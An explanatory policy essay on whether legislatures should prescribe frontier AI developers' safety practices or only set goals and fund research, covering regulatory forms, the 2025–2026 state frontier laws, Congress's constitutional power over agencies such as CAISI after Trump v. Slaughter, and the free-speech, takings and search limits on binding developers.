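# Should legislatures prescribe AI developers' safety practices, or only set goals and fund work?

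## What it means to prescribe a practice, set a goal or fund work

Frontier AI laws aim to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models from causing severe harm, and they apply to few companies. California's statute, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes it, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Other laws and bills set somewhat different thresholds, based on computing power, revenue or spending, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the obvious examples of covered companies under any of them.

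A legislature can act on such a company in three broad ways. It can order the company to follow a named practice, such as running a particular test before releasing a model. It can order the company to reach a result, or to manage a risk carefully, and leave the method open. Or it can announce an aim and pay for work toward it, without ordering the company to do anything. People often confuse the last two because they say "set a goal" for both. A goal in a statute may be a duty that a court will enforce or only a statement of hope. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, counts only binding commands as regulations, not voluntary guidelines or stated aspirations. Such a command usually comes from an agency, but it can also come from a court or directly from the legislature.

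### What a developer decides before release

Opponents of detailed AI law say that legislators should stay out of developers' operational choices, such as how to train and test a model. A frontier training run is long and expensive, and the developer does a lot of planning and internal checking beforehand, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. The developer chooses the training data and may leave out hazardous material, such as detailed virology. After the main run, it trains the model further to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Its staff then test the model for dangerous abilities. They decide what to test for, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how much effort to put into the test, since a weak test can miss an ability. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls this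 work elicitation. The best way to do it can differ a good deal from one model to the next, which gives a company's own employees an advantage over outsiders.

The developer next compares the results with its safety framework, its written account of how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Someone then has to judge which controls are enough, such as filters that block answers about pathogens, monitoring of suspicious accounts, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. The company also decides whether to release the model, whether to let outside testers see it first, and whether to offer it to everyone or only to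 selected customers. A law can regulate any or none of these decisions.

### One aim, written six ways

The wordings below share one aim, that an AI model should not help anyone build a biological weapon. Legislators already pursue this aim. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the Illinois law of July 2026 covers help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The wordings are illustrations, and their numbers and test are invented.

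| Form | Illustrative wording | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | "The agency shall award $50 million a year for research on preventing AI assistance with biological weapons." | Everything, including whether to seek the money or use the findings. |
| National goal | "It is the policy of the United States that AI models should not help anyone build a biological weapon." | Everything; ignoring the goal carries no penalty. |
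| Duty of care | "A frontier developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon." | Which precautions are reasonable, until a court or regulator disagrees. |
| Performance standard | "A frontier developer shall not release a model that raises novices' success rate on hazardous laboratory tasks by more than 5 percentage points over internet search alone." | How to get under the limit and, if the law fixes no method of measurement, how to prove it. |
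| Duty to keep and follow a safety framework | "A frontier developer shall write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting the risk that its models help anyone build a biological weapon." | Which tests, thresholds and safeguards go into the framework it must then follow. |
| Prescriptive rule | "Before release, a frontier developer shall run the Pathogen Methods Test, with 100 attempts per question, and shall not release a model that scores above 20 percent." | How to bring the score down, but not how to test. |

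The big step is from the national goal to the duty of care, because a developer can break the law only from the duty of care onward. The grant does contain a command ("shall award"), but it binds the agency that hands out the money, not the developer.

A duty of care is a general legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The closest equivalent in American safety law is the general duty in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Neither duty names specific precautions. Firms work these out for themselves because they fear the penalty, and the National Academies give the example of the small signs that maintenance staff put out on wet floors. A company that took every sensible step and still had an accident has met a duty of reasonable care, but whether it has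 met a duty to keep a workplace free of hazards depends on the condition of the workplace.

A performance standard is a legal duty to reach a stated, measurable result by any method. Under US fuel economy rules, for example, an automaker must hit an average across its fleet but may do so through lighter cars, smaller engines or a different mix of models. A performance standard depends on a measure that people trust. A car's fuel use is easy enough to measure. It is harder to measure how much a model helps a would-be weapon maker, because someone has to choose which novices to test, which tasks to give them and which group to compare them with, and those choices could move the result by more than 5 points.

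The safety-framework duty is an example of management-based regulation, which requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan for them and follow it. It is the only wording in the table that closely matches current AI law. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The statute describes the framework's contents as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The words "comply with" oblige the developer to obey the thresholds it chose for itself, when it would otherwise only owe the public a document.

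A prescriptive rule is a legal duty to carry out a named practice. The version in the table combines a practice (the test) with a result (the pass mark). A developer whose model scores 30 percent could retrain it on different data or teach it to refuse, whereas a stricter rule would also specify the remedy. Schuett and colleagues give a realistic example, a requirement that developers fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its behavior.

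### Overlapping labels

These forms of regulation also go by other names. "Goal-based regulation" covers laws that fix an aim and leave the method to the regulated firm, including performance standards, management-based regulation and duties of care. Schuett and colleagues use "principle-based" for much the same group. "Performance-based" is more ambiguous, because some professionals use it for limits on results and others for duties to run a safety management program. The National Academies avoid this confusion by asking whether a law requires a means or an end, and whether it targets one contributor to the problem (such as a valve or a braking distance) or the whole problem. A prescriptive rule requires a means aimed at one contributor, while a performance standard typically requires an end for one contributor. Management-based regulation requires a means aimed at the whole problem, and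 a general duty requires an end for the whole problem.

Under this scheme, management-based regulation is prescriptive in a sense. A firm may choose its own safeguards, but it may not replace the risk analysis with something it thinks works better.

The boundaries between these approaches are also blurry. In *Wood v. General Motors Corp.* (1988), the court observed that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, discussing the case, replies that a later technology may do the job more cheaply, and that only the first wording would let carmakers adopt it. A 2018 research paper for the UK government found that regulation is rarely purely goals-based or purely rules-based. Goals come with non-binding guidelines or safe harbors (practices that count as compliance), and rules come with exceptions.

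### Who writes the specifics

How specific a duty is and who writes the specifics are separate choices. People often argue about them as if they were one, and in textbook cases they do go together. Policymakers settle the content of a 70 mile per hour speed limit in advance, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed leaves the content to the driver. For each requirement, Schuett and colleagues ask first how specific it should be at most, and then whether the legislature, a regulator or a standard-setting organization should supply the detail.

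A legislature could write the biology test and its pass mark into the statute. It could instead tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, to publish a test that developers must pass. Giving an agency the power to fill in binding detail like this is called delegation. The statute might then be only a few lines long and the developer's duty just as exact. The law could also give the job to an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that checks a developer's safety work. Or the developer could put its own test into its safety framework, and the law could hold it to the result. All four arrangements may bind the developer to a named test with a pass mark, but they differ in who picks the test, who can replace it and how long replacing it takes.

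The complaint that Congress cannot design a biology test is about who writes the rule, so delegating the task to an agency may answer it. Delegation does not help with the complaint that nobody yet knows how to design a good test, which is about how specific the rule should be.

A legal duty can be more or less specific. Schuett and colleagues word one duty, to test a model before release, at several levels of detail. The most abstract version requires companies to use adequate methods to test their systems. A middle version mentions capability tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), lists the kinds of ability to look for, brings in independent testers and requires companies to take the results into account when deciding whether to release. The most specific version sets out the whole testing regime. In 2024, they preferred to keep testing duties fairly abstract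 at every level of law, because the science was young and the expertise was inside the companies. They wanted duties to report information to be quite specific. A single statute can reasonably combine abstract testing duties with specific reporting duties.

### The goals-and-funding view

Legislators could be right to leave methods to a government agency but wrong to leave them to private AI developers. Many people intuitively treat the two cases alike. They think legislators, as generalists, should tell an agency what to achieve, pay for it and let those who do the work choose the method. They extend this view to AI developers, who also do skilled technical work, and conclude that lawmakers should set a goal, fund research toward it and stay out of operational choices.

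The part about expertise has serious support. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, and that regulators know less than developers do. Their example is a law that bans developers from using any racial variable. A model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes, and the ban may stop the developer from finding that out. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. For Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recommends requirements for frontier companies "without being too prescriptive about how they should be met."

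Yet all of these writers want binding duties of some kind. Coglianese and Crum chose the leash as their metaphor because a person has to keep hold of it, and they want the law to make firms do so. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point, and the British proposal would set requirements that companies must meet. If developers know best how to make a model safe, that supports leaving the method to them much more strongly than it supports leaving out the duty. The case for leaving out the duty also has to assume that developers will do enough without being obliged to, or that public money and a stated goal will move them. Schuett and colleagues assume something close to the opposite, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest.

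Some people come closer to the full view. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries." Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes this remark and rejects it, citing lost privacy and the spread of misinformation after two decades of self-regulation by digital platforms. That record is a reason to be suspicious of self-regulation, but it concerns a different product and cannot show what AI developers would do. President Trump has also encouraged "self-policing" in the AI industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

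### Where the law stood in December 2026

Three states had frontier safety statutes. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, and all three define a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Congress had not passed a comparable law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act had been before the House since July 23, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other bills and plans, which range from requiring a shutdown capability to banning superintelligence. On December 4, AP found no clear consensus about which ideas would make it into a final law. Lawmakers also disagreed about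 preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

At the federal level, commitments specific to frontier safety were mostly voluntary. The heads of six companies had signed an accord with Trump in September that relied largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had also agreed to let CAISI test models before release.

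## How far a legislature may direct executive agencies

The goals-and-funding view takes government agencies as its model. American law does not require Congress to leave methods to an agency, though doing so may be good advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2018) concludes that a statute directing or prohibiting most forms of agency action does not violate the separation of powers. An agency generally has only the powers that Congress has given it, and Congress can later enlarge, narrow or withdraw them.

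### Four tools of statutory control

The researchers sort Congress's tools into structure, delegated powers, procedure and funding. Structure covers who runs an agency and where it is placed within the government. Congress put five commissioners in charge of the Securities and Exchange Commission but a single secretary in charge of the Department of Energy, and it placed the National Nuclear Security Administration inside that department. Congress can also set qualifications for agency heads. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency must have a demonstrated understanding of capital markets, and a statute could similarly require the head of an AI office to have worked on machine learning.

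Delegated powers allow finer control, because precise wording leaves the agency less discretion. Congress can make a power expire on a fixed date. It can require an agency to report a planned step and then wait, as it did for the choice of a nuclear waste site, so that Congress has time to pass a law against the plan. It can also undo what an agency has already done, as when it overturned an Interior Department rule on protecting streams in 2017.

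Procedural rules govern how an agency reaches a decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to issue a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, take public comments, explain the final version and wait 30 days before it takes effect. Congress can replace or add to these steps for a particular subject, as it has for many rules under the Clean Air Act.

Congress has almost complete control over agencies' money, including how they may spend it. A rider, a condition in a spending law, can forbid an agency to spend anything on a particular activity. Congress has used riders to keep the Justice Department from blocking certain states' medical marijuana laws, and to make the Defense Department give 30 days' notice before moving a detainee out of Guantanamo Bay. An agency also may not simply withhold money that Congress meant it to spend. So a legislature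 could give agencies quite detailed orders even if it only set budgets.

### What Congress may not do

Most of the constitutional limits concern who gives an order and who carries it out, rather than how detailed the order may be.

Congress can bind an agency only by enacting a law, which requires passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. In the leading case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a statute let the attorney general suspend an immigrant's deportation but also let either house of Congress reverse that decision by its own vote. The House reversed the suspension of Jagdish Chadha's deportation. Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into statutes over 50 years, and the Supreme Court treated their popularity as a reason for closer scrutiny. It reasoned that, without the veto clause, only new legislation could have forced the attorney general to deport Chadha.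 The House's vote therefore had the effect of a law and had to go through the same process as one. For the same reason, a committee may object to an agency's plan but cannot block it.

Congress also may not carry out the law itself or through someone it controls. A 1985 deficit-reduction act required the president to order spending cuts determined by the comptroller general, who runs Congress's audit office. Only Congress could start the process of removing the comptroller general. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that such an officer may not perform executive functions, because Congress would then be controlling the execution of its own law. After passing a statute, Congress can control how it is carried out only by passing another statute.

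Congress ran into the same problem when it agreed to hand two federal airports in the Washington area to a regional authority, on the condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's major decisions. In 1991 the Supreme Court found the board unconstitutional whether its power was executive or legislative, because members of Congress cannot hold executive power and can use legislative power only by passing a law.

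Congress may create an office and set qualifications for it, but it may not choose the person who fills it. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) concerned the Federal Election Commission, which wrote binding rules and could sue people for breaking election law. Congressional leaders had appointed some of its members. The Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer, whom the president, a department head or a court must appoint. It treated powers to investigate and inform differently, because these can serve only to help Congress legislate. That distinction matters for AI because much of the government's work on it so far consists of testing models and reporting the results.

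The content of an instruction makes it invalid in only a few areas. Congress once ordered the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any citizen born in Jerusalem who asked for it. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the order because the president alone decides which foreign states and governments to recognize. Routine model testing has little to do with that power. Congress also may not use its control of money to punish named officials, as it tried to do in the 1940s by cutting off their salaries.

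### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, Congress could also protect the heads of an agency from dismissal by a president who disliked their decisions. The Supreme Court took away most of that power on June 29, 2026.

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's statute allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the restriction by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

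Chief Justice Roberts started from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that one person cannot execute all the laws, so officers must act on the president's behalf, and that the president cannot answer for them without being able to dismiss them. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies in federal court are all ways of executing the law. Slaughter argued that Congress had built dozens of agencies in reliance on the old rule. Roberts answered that agencies shielded from the president tend to become more obedient to Congress, and that voters need to know whom to blame.

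The holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* covers only the FTC, but its reasoning applies more widely. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of judges on bodies such as the Tax Court, or of lower-ranking officers whom an agency head appoints. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, thinks the wording is broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees, the ABA Journal reports. The Court said, however, that Congress may still set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions.

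The Federal Reserve is the one exception so far. On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to let Lisa Cook remain a governor while she fought her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority upheld the governors' protection because the Fed follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of political control. The majority also held that Cook was entitled to notice and a hearing, but did not decide whether Trump had good cause to fire her. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, quotes Justice Kavanaugh's view that only legislation could end the Fed's protection. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw a "serious tension" between the two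 rulings. An AI safety commission would have no such early predecessor, so its drafters should assume that the president could fire its members.

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the ruling's consequences. Congress has given independent agencies wide powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it expected their heads to be hard to dismiss. Those powers remain, and the president now controls them. Gorsuch thinks Congress would struggle to take them back, because a president would veto the attempt and Congress might then need two-thirds of both houses to recover powers it gave away by simple majority. He wants the Court to respond by enforcing limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over.

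Justice Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, begins by noting that the Constitution does not address removal. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had responded by creating agencies at some distance from party politics, and she thought the Court should respect that arrangement. She also argued that other safeguards depend on limits to the president's removal power. A rule that reserves seats for both parties does little if the president can fire everyone from one of them, as recently happened at the FTC. Her list of agencies at risk includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, which AI policy writers might otherwise have treated as models. Although she and Justice Gorsuch voted differently, both think Congress may have granted these powers only because it expected the agencies to be independent.

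Congress can still respond by taking powers back, breaking agencies up, refusing to confirm nominees or adding procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service. A quorum rule would stop an agency from acting with too many seats empty, and a supermajority rule could require the vote of at least one member from the other party. The Service warns that such rules may leave an agency slow or unable to act, which is a serious drawback for AI safety. Although these measures can restrain an overactive regulator, they cannot make a passive one carry out tests.

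Congress can still direct an executive agency through a specific statutory command. *Slaughter* concerns who may dismiss officials and does not change Congress's power to instruct them by law. An official who fears dismissal may be slow to carry out an instruction that the president dislikes, but a missed deadline or an unwritten report is easy to detect. If anything, the ruling strengthens the case for precise drafting, because any discretion Congress now leaves to a regulator in effect goes to the president.

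### Why leave an agency room at all?

The law lets legislatures direct agencies closely, so whether they should hold back is largely a question of prudence. The usual argument for restraint is that agencies have more expertise. An agency can hire people who know a subject and keep them working on it for years, while a legislator may vote on AI one week and farm subsidies the next.

Gorsuch is skeptical that agencies work this way. William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner behind the 1935 case, was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, and he seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty and perhaps through his ties with lumber companies. Gorsuch also observes that policy nearly always involves trading one value against another, even when experts make it. That seems right, and it suggests a limit on what Congress should leave to them. Specialists are better placed than Congress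 to decide how to measure whether a model helps a novice grow a pathogen, but they have no special claim to decide how much of that risk the public should accept.

Speed is another reason. A binding rule normally has to go through notice and comment, but a statement of policy or an internal procedure does not. A protocol that CAISI follows in its own testing would probably count as an internal procedure, so its staff could revise it in days. To revise a protocol in a statute, Congress would need a majority in both houses and the president's signature, and CAISI would have to keep using an outdated test in the meantime.

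Loose wording can be just as hard to correct, though, and may be harder if Gorsuch is right about vetoes. A president has a strong motive to veto a bill that reduces presidential power but little motive to veto one that frees an agency from an obsolete test. An expiry date helps with both loose wording and obsolete tests, because the power or the test lapses unless Congress renews it, but a good provision can lapse too.

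Loose direction also makes policy less stable. After *Slaughter*, Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts larger swings in agency policy from one administration to the next. An agency may also drop a program that Congress assumed would continue. The Indian Health Service once ended a program for children that it had been paying for out of a lump-sum appropriation. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Court let the decision stand, noting that Congress can always restrict an agency's choices in the statute itself.

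### Levers short of a new instruction

Congress can accept a loosely worded mandate partly because it has other ways to influence an agency. The budget comes up every year, so a committee that thinks an agency is neglecting part of its job can cut the agency's funds or earmark money for the neglected work. The Senate can also question nominees about their plans and refuse to confirm those who give bad answers.

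Committees can also hold hearings and demand documents. An official who willfully defies a valid subpoena commits a crime, and the threat of prosecution sometimes works. In 1996 the White House handed over a thousand documents about the firing of its travel office staff on the day the House was due to vote on a contempt resolution. The threat is weakest when the president has told the official to withhold the information. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and the Congressional Research Service considers a prosecution unlikely in such cases.

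An agency exists in law to carry out the purposes in its statutes, and it has no shareholders whose interests might conflict with those purposes. A clear statement of purpose helps staff decide what to do when the statute is vague, and gives a legislative committee a standard to hold them to. It does not guarantee effort, but combined with a budget and regular questioning, it gives an agency reasons to pursue a goal even when the statute does not spell out the steps.

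### The contrast with Britain

The British Parliament faces fewer legal limits than Congress, and different political ones. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so Parliament may direct a ministry as closely as it likes and may protect a regulator's board from dismissal by ministers. Many Acts let either house annul a minister's regulations by a simple vote, much like the veto the US Supreme Court rejected in *Chadha*. But ministers sit in Parliament and normally command a majority in the House of Commons. They write most of the laws that bind their own departments, and only a minister can propose new spending. A government can usually get a statutory instruction changed if it finds it out of date. Detailed instructions are therefore less likely to stay in force after they become outdated in Britain than in the United States, but they are also a weaker check on ministers.

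### How tightly could Congress instruct CAISI?

Suppose Congress wants CAISI to test models for biological weapons risk. It could write any of the illustrative instructions below, which reuse the invented Pathogen Methods Test. The right-hand column shows how the cases above apply to each.

| Illustrative instruction | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| "CAISI shall test frontier models for their ability to help build biological weapons." | Valid. CAISI chooses the tests. |
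| "Within 30 days of receiving a model, CAISI shall run the Pathogen Methods Test, with 100 attempts per question, and send the results to Congress." | Valid, despite the detail. |
| "CAISI shall spend no money on testing models for political bias." | Valid, as a rider. |
| "CAISI shall report any change in the test to Congress and wait 60 days before adopting it." | Valid. Congress can stop the change only by passing a law. |
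| "CAISI shall not change the test without the approval of the Senate Commerce Committee." | Invalid under *Chadha*. |
| "The Speaker of the House shall appoint CAISI's director." | Invalid under *Buckley* if the director has significant legal authority, such as power to issue binding rules. |
| "The president may remove CAISI's director only for neglect of duty." | Probably invalid if the director heads an independent CAISI that enforces rules against companies. Uncertain if the director is a lower-ranking officer or only tests and reports. |

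The first two instructions are equally lawful, but either could go wrong. Under the broad one, CAISI could run a single shallow test and claim compliance. Under the detailed one, it would have to keep running the named test even after the questions had leaked into training data or every new model scored too high for the results to be informative.

A better instruction would set strict requirements only on matters Congress can judge and leave the rest to CAISI. It could name the risks that CAISI must examine, set a deadline for each test, and require a written explanation of the methods and amount of effort behind each one. It could require CAISI to review its tests every six months without dictating their content. Such fixed duties are also easier to enforce. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a discrete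 action that the law requires, but cannot order general compliance with a broad mandate. Meeting a 30-day deadline is much closer to a discrete action than testing models well, although someone with standing would still have to sue.

Congress might also worry that a president would hide an embarrassing test result. It could require CAISI to report directly to Congress, as the Treasury secretary has had to do since 1789. Or it could put a separate testing office in the legislative branch, where the president could not dismiss its officials. The *Slaughter* majority left room for bodies that only assist Congress, but such an office could only investigate and inform, not order a company to fix a model or keep it off the market.

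CAISI and legislative offices can test a model only if they have access to it. Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, but they did so voluntarily. Even a strict instruction to the agency does not oblige any of them to hand over their next model.

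## How far a legislature may bind private developers, and where the comparison with agencies fails

Congress could turn those five voluntary agreements into a legal duty under its power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court reads broadly. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court let Congress set wages and hours for workers making goods that crossed state lines. Frontier developers sell access to their models nationwide, so rules on how they train and test those models would fall well within the same power. One limit comes from *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which five justices agreed that Congress may not use the commerce power to force people into a market they have stayed out of. That limit would not exempt frontier developers, who are already in the market. States need no specific grant of power, because they may legislate generally on health and safety.

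*Chadha* and *Buckley* protect the division of power between Congress and the president, in which a company has no part. No constitutional principle reserves laboratory decisions for a company's managers. Courts uphold ordinary economic regulation if the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, even though it accepted that the requirement might often be needless and wasteful. By that standard, a statute ordering every frontier developer to run the hypothetical Pathogen Methods Test would probably be valid even if better tests existed.

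Companies do have rights, though, and these get in the way of some duties much more than others.

### Free speech and published safety documents

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a law that makes a company publish something is easier to challenge than one that regulates its conduct. Developers may argue that a model's answers, or weights released for download, are speech, and courts have not settled the question. But a duty to test a model or guard it against theft mainly regulates conduct. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that the First Amendment allows rules on commerce or conduct to burden speech incidentally.

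*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to compelled statements. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a sale, gets an intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about advertising by an electric utility. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement that didn't mention that clients who lost might owe litigation costs. It lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly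 burdensome.

Courts used to apply *Zauderer* to most factual disclosures by businesses. That became less certain after *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centers to tell clients about state services that included abortion. The Court declined to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is controversial. Later courts extended this reasoning beyond abortion. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that some struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer could likewise argue that scientists disagree about the risk that its model helps someone grow a pathogen.

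Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, are closer to AI safety law. One blocked a law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, because it required businesses to "opine on" those risks. The other blocked a law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar topics, but the judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing content-moderation policies.

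The same court made a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority treated reports on emissions from a company's own operations as commercial speech, compared them to product warnings for investors, and found that they probably pass the intermediate test. It found that reports on emissions by suppliers and customers probably fail because they concern the conduct of others.

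The second climate law required reports on climate-related financial risk, and the court found the whole law probably unconstitutional. In such a report, a company predicts future legislation, lawsuits and reputational harm, and judges how climate change should affect its plans. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the majority saw these predictions and judgments as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject. The ruling is preliminary and does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

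*Sanchez* suggests how the Ninth Circuit might treat the different duties in a frontier safety law, though the case was not about AI. A duty to publish which tests a developer ran, what the model scored and which safeguards are in place looks like a report on the company's own operations, while a duty to publish an opinion on how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe looks more like the climate-risk report. A safety framework falls somewhere between the two, because it describes the developer's own procedures, much like an existing content policy, but also reflects judgments about which risks are serious and how much risk is acceptable. California could argue that these judgments are technical and that AI risk is less partisan than climate change, though the second argument may weaken as AI becomes a bigger political issue.

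Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about their products rather than judgments, and to avoid making them adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. Sending reports to a regulator instead of the public may also help, but the Ninth Circuit blocked the social media law even though it had companies submit their reports to the state.

Under the First Amendment, a direct command can be easier to defend than a disclosure requirement, though disclosure is often considered the mildest form of regulation and may be so politically. One reason the climate-risk law failed was that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of requiring companies to report on them. By the same logic, a state might find it easier to require a developer to keep its model under a set risk threshold than to require a written account of the model's dangers. Free speech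 law therefore gives legislators little reason to prefer disclosure requirements to direct rules.

### Trade secrets and evaluators on site

A developer's training methods and choice of data may be trade secrets, meaning information that the owner takes steps to keep secret and that is valuable because rivals do not have it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets as property, which the government may not take without paying. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides, and objected when Congress let the agency disclose the data and use them to assess rivals' products.

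The outcome depended on when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, Congress promised by statute to keep trade secrets confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, companies had notice in the statute that their data could be disclosed, and Monsanto submitted data anyway in exchange for the right to sell its products, so disclosing that data was not a taking. A legislature that expects to want certain information from AI developers should therefore announce the requirement early and be careful about promising secrecy it may later regret.

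When a rule reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts usually weigh the economic harm, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations. Companies sometimes win under this test. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), another federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that would have made cigarette companies reveal their ingredients brand by brand.

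Frontier safety laws are less exposed to this kind of claim. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) adds that the public interest is stronger when a disclosure concerns mass deaths or billion-dollar damage. But the details a company most wants to redact may be the ones an outside expert needs. Giving a regulator the unredacted version would partly solve this problem.

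A law could also require developers to admit outside evaluators to their offices. California once required farms to let union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, whatever the economic harm, because it took away the owners' right to keep people out. The Court added that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings, since the government may make access a condition of a permit or other benefit. An inspector who visits a licensed developer to check its security would probably fit this exception. A private evaluator with a permanent desk and no link to a license looks more like a union organizer. Remote access to a model raises less of a problem because nobody enters the building.

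Even when a taking occurs, the Constitution requires payment but does not forbid the policy. Congress could proceed and let developers claim compensation, although the bill for a frontier developer's most valuable secrets might be large.

### Searches and inspections

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises and records as well as homes. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and a hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The city could still get the records without a warrant by using an administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue without suspecting a crime and which the hotel can contest before handing anything over.

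The Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, which have long had so much government oversight that their owners can expect little privacy. In *Patel* it listed only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running automobile junkyards. It left out hotels partly because nothing about running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. A legislature could say that frontier AI poses such a risk, but the industry has no long history of close regulation, so a drafter should not count on the Court adding it to the list.

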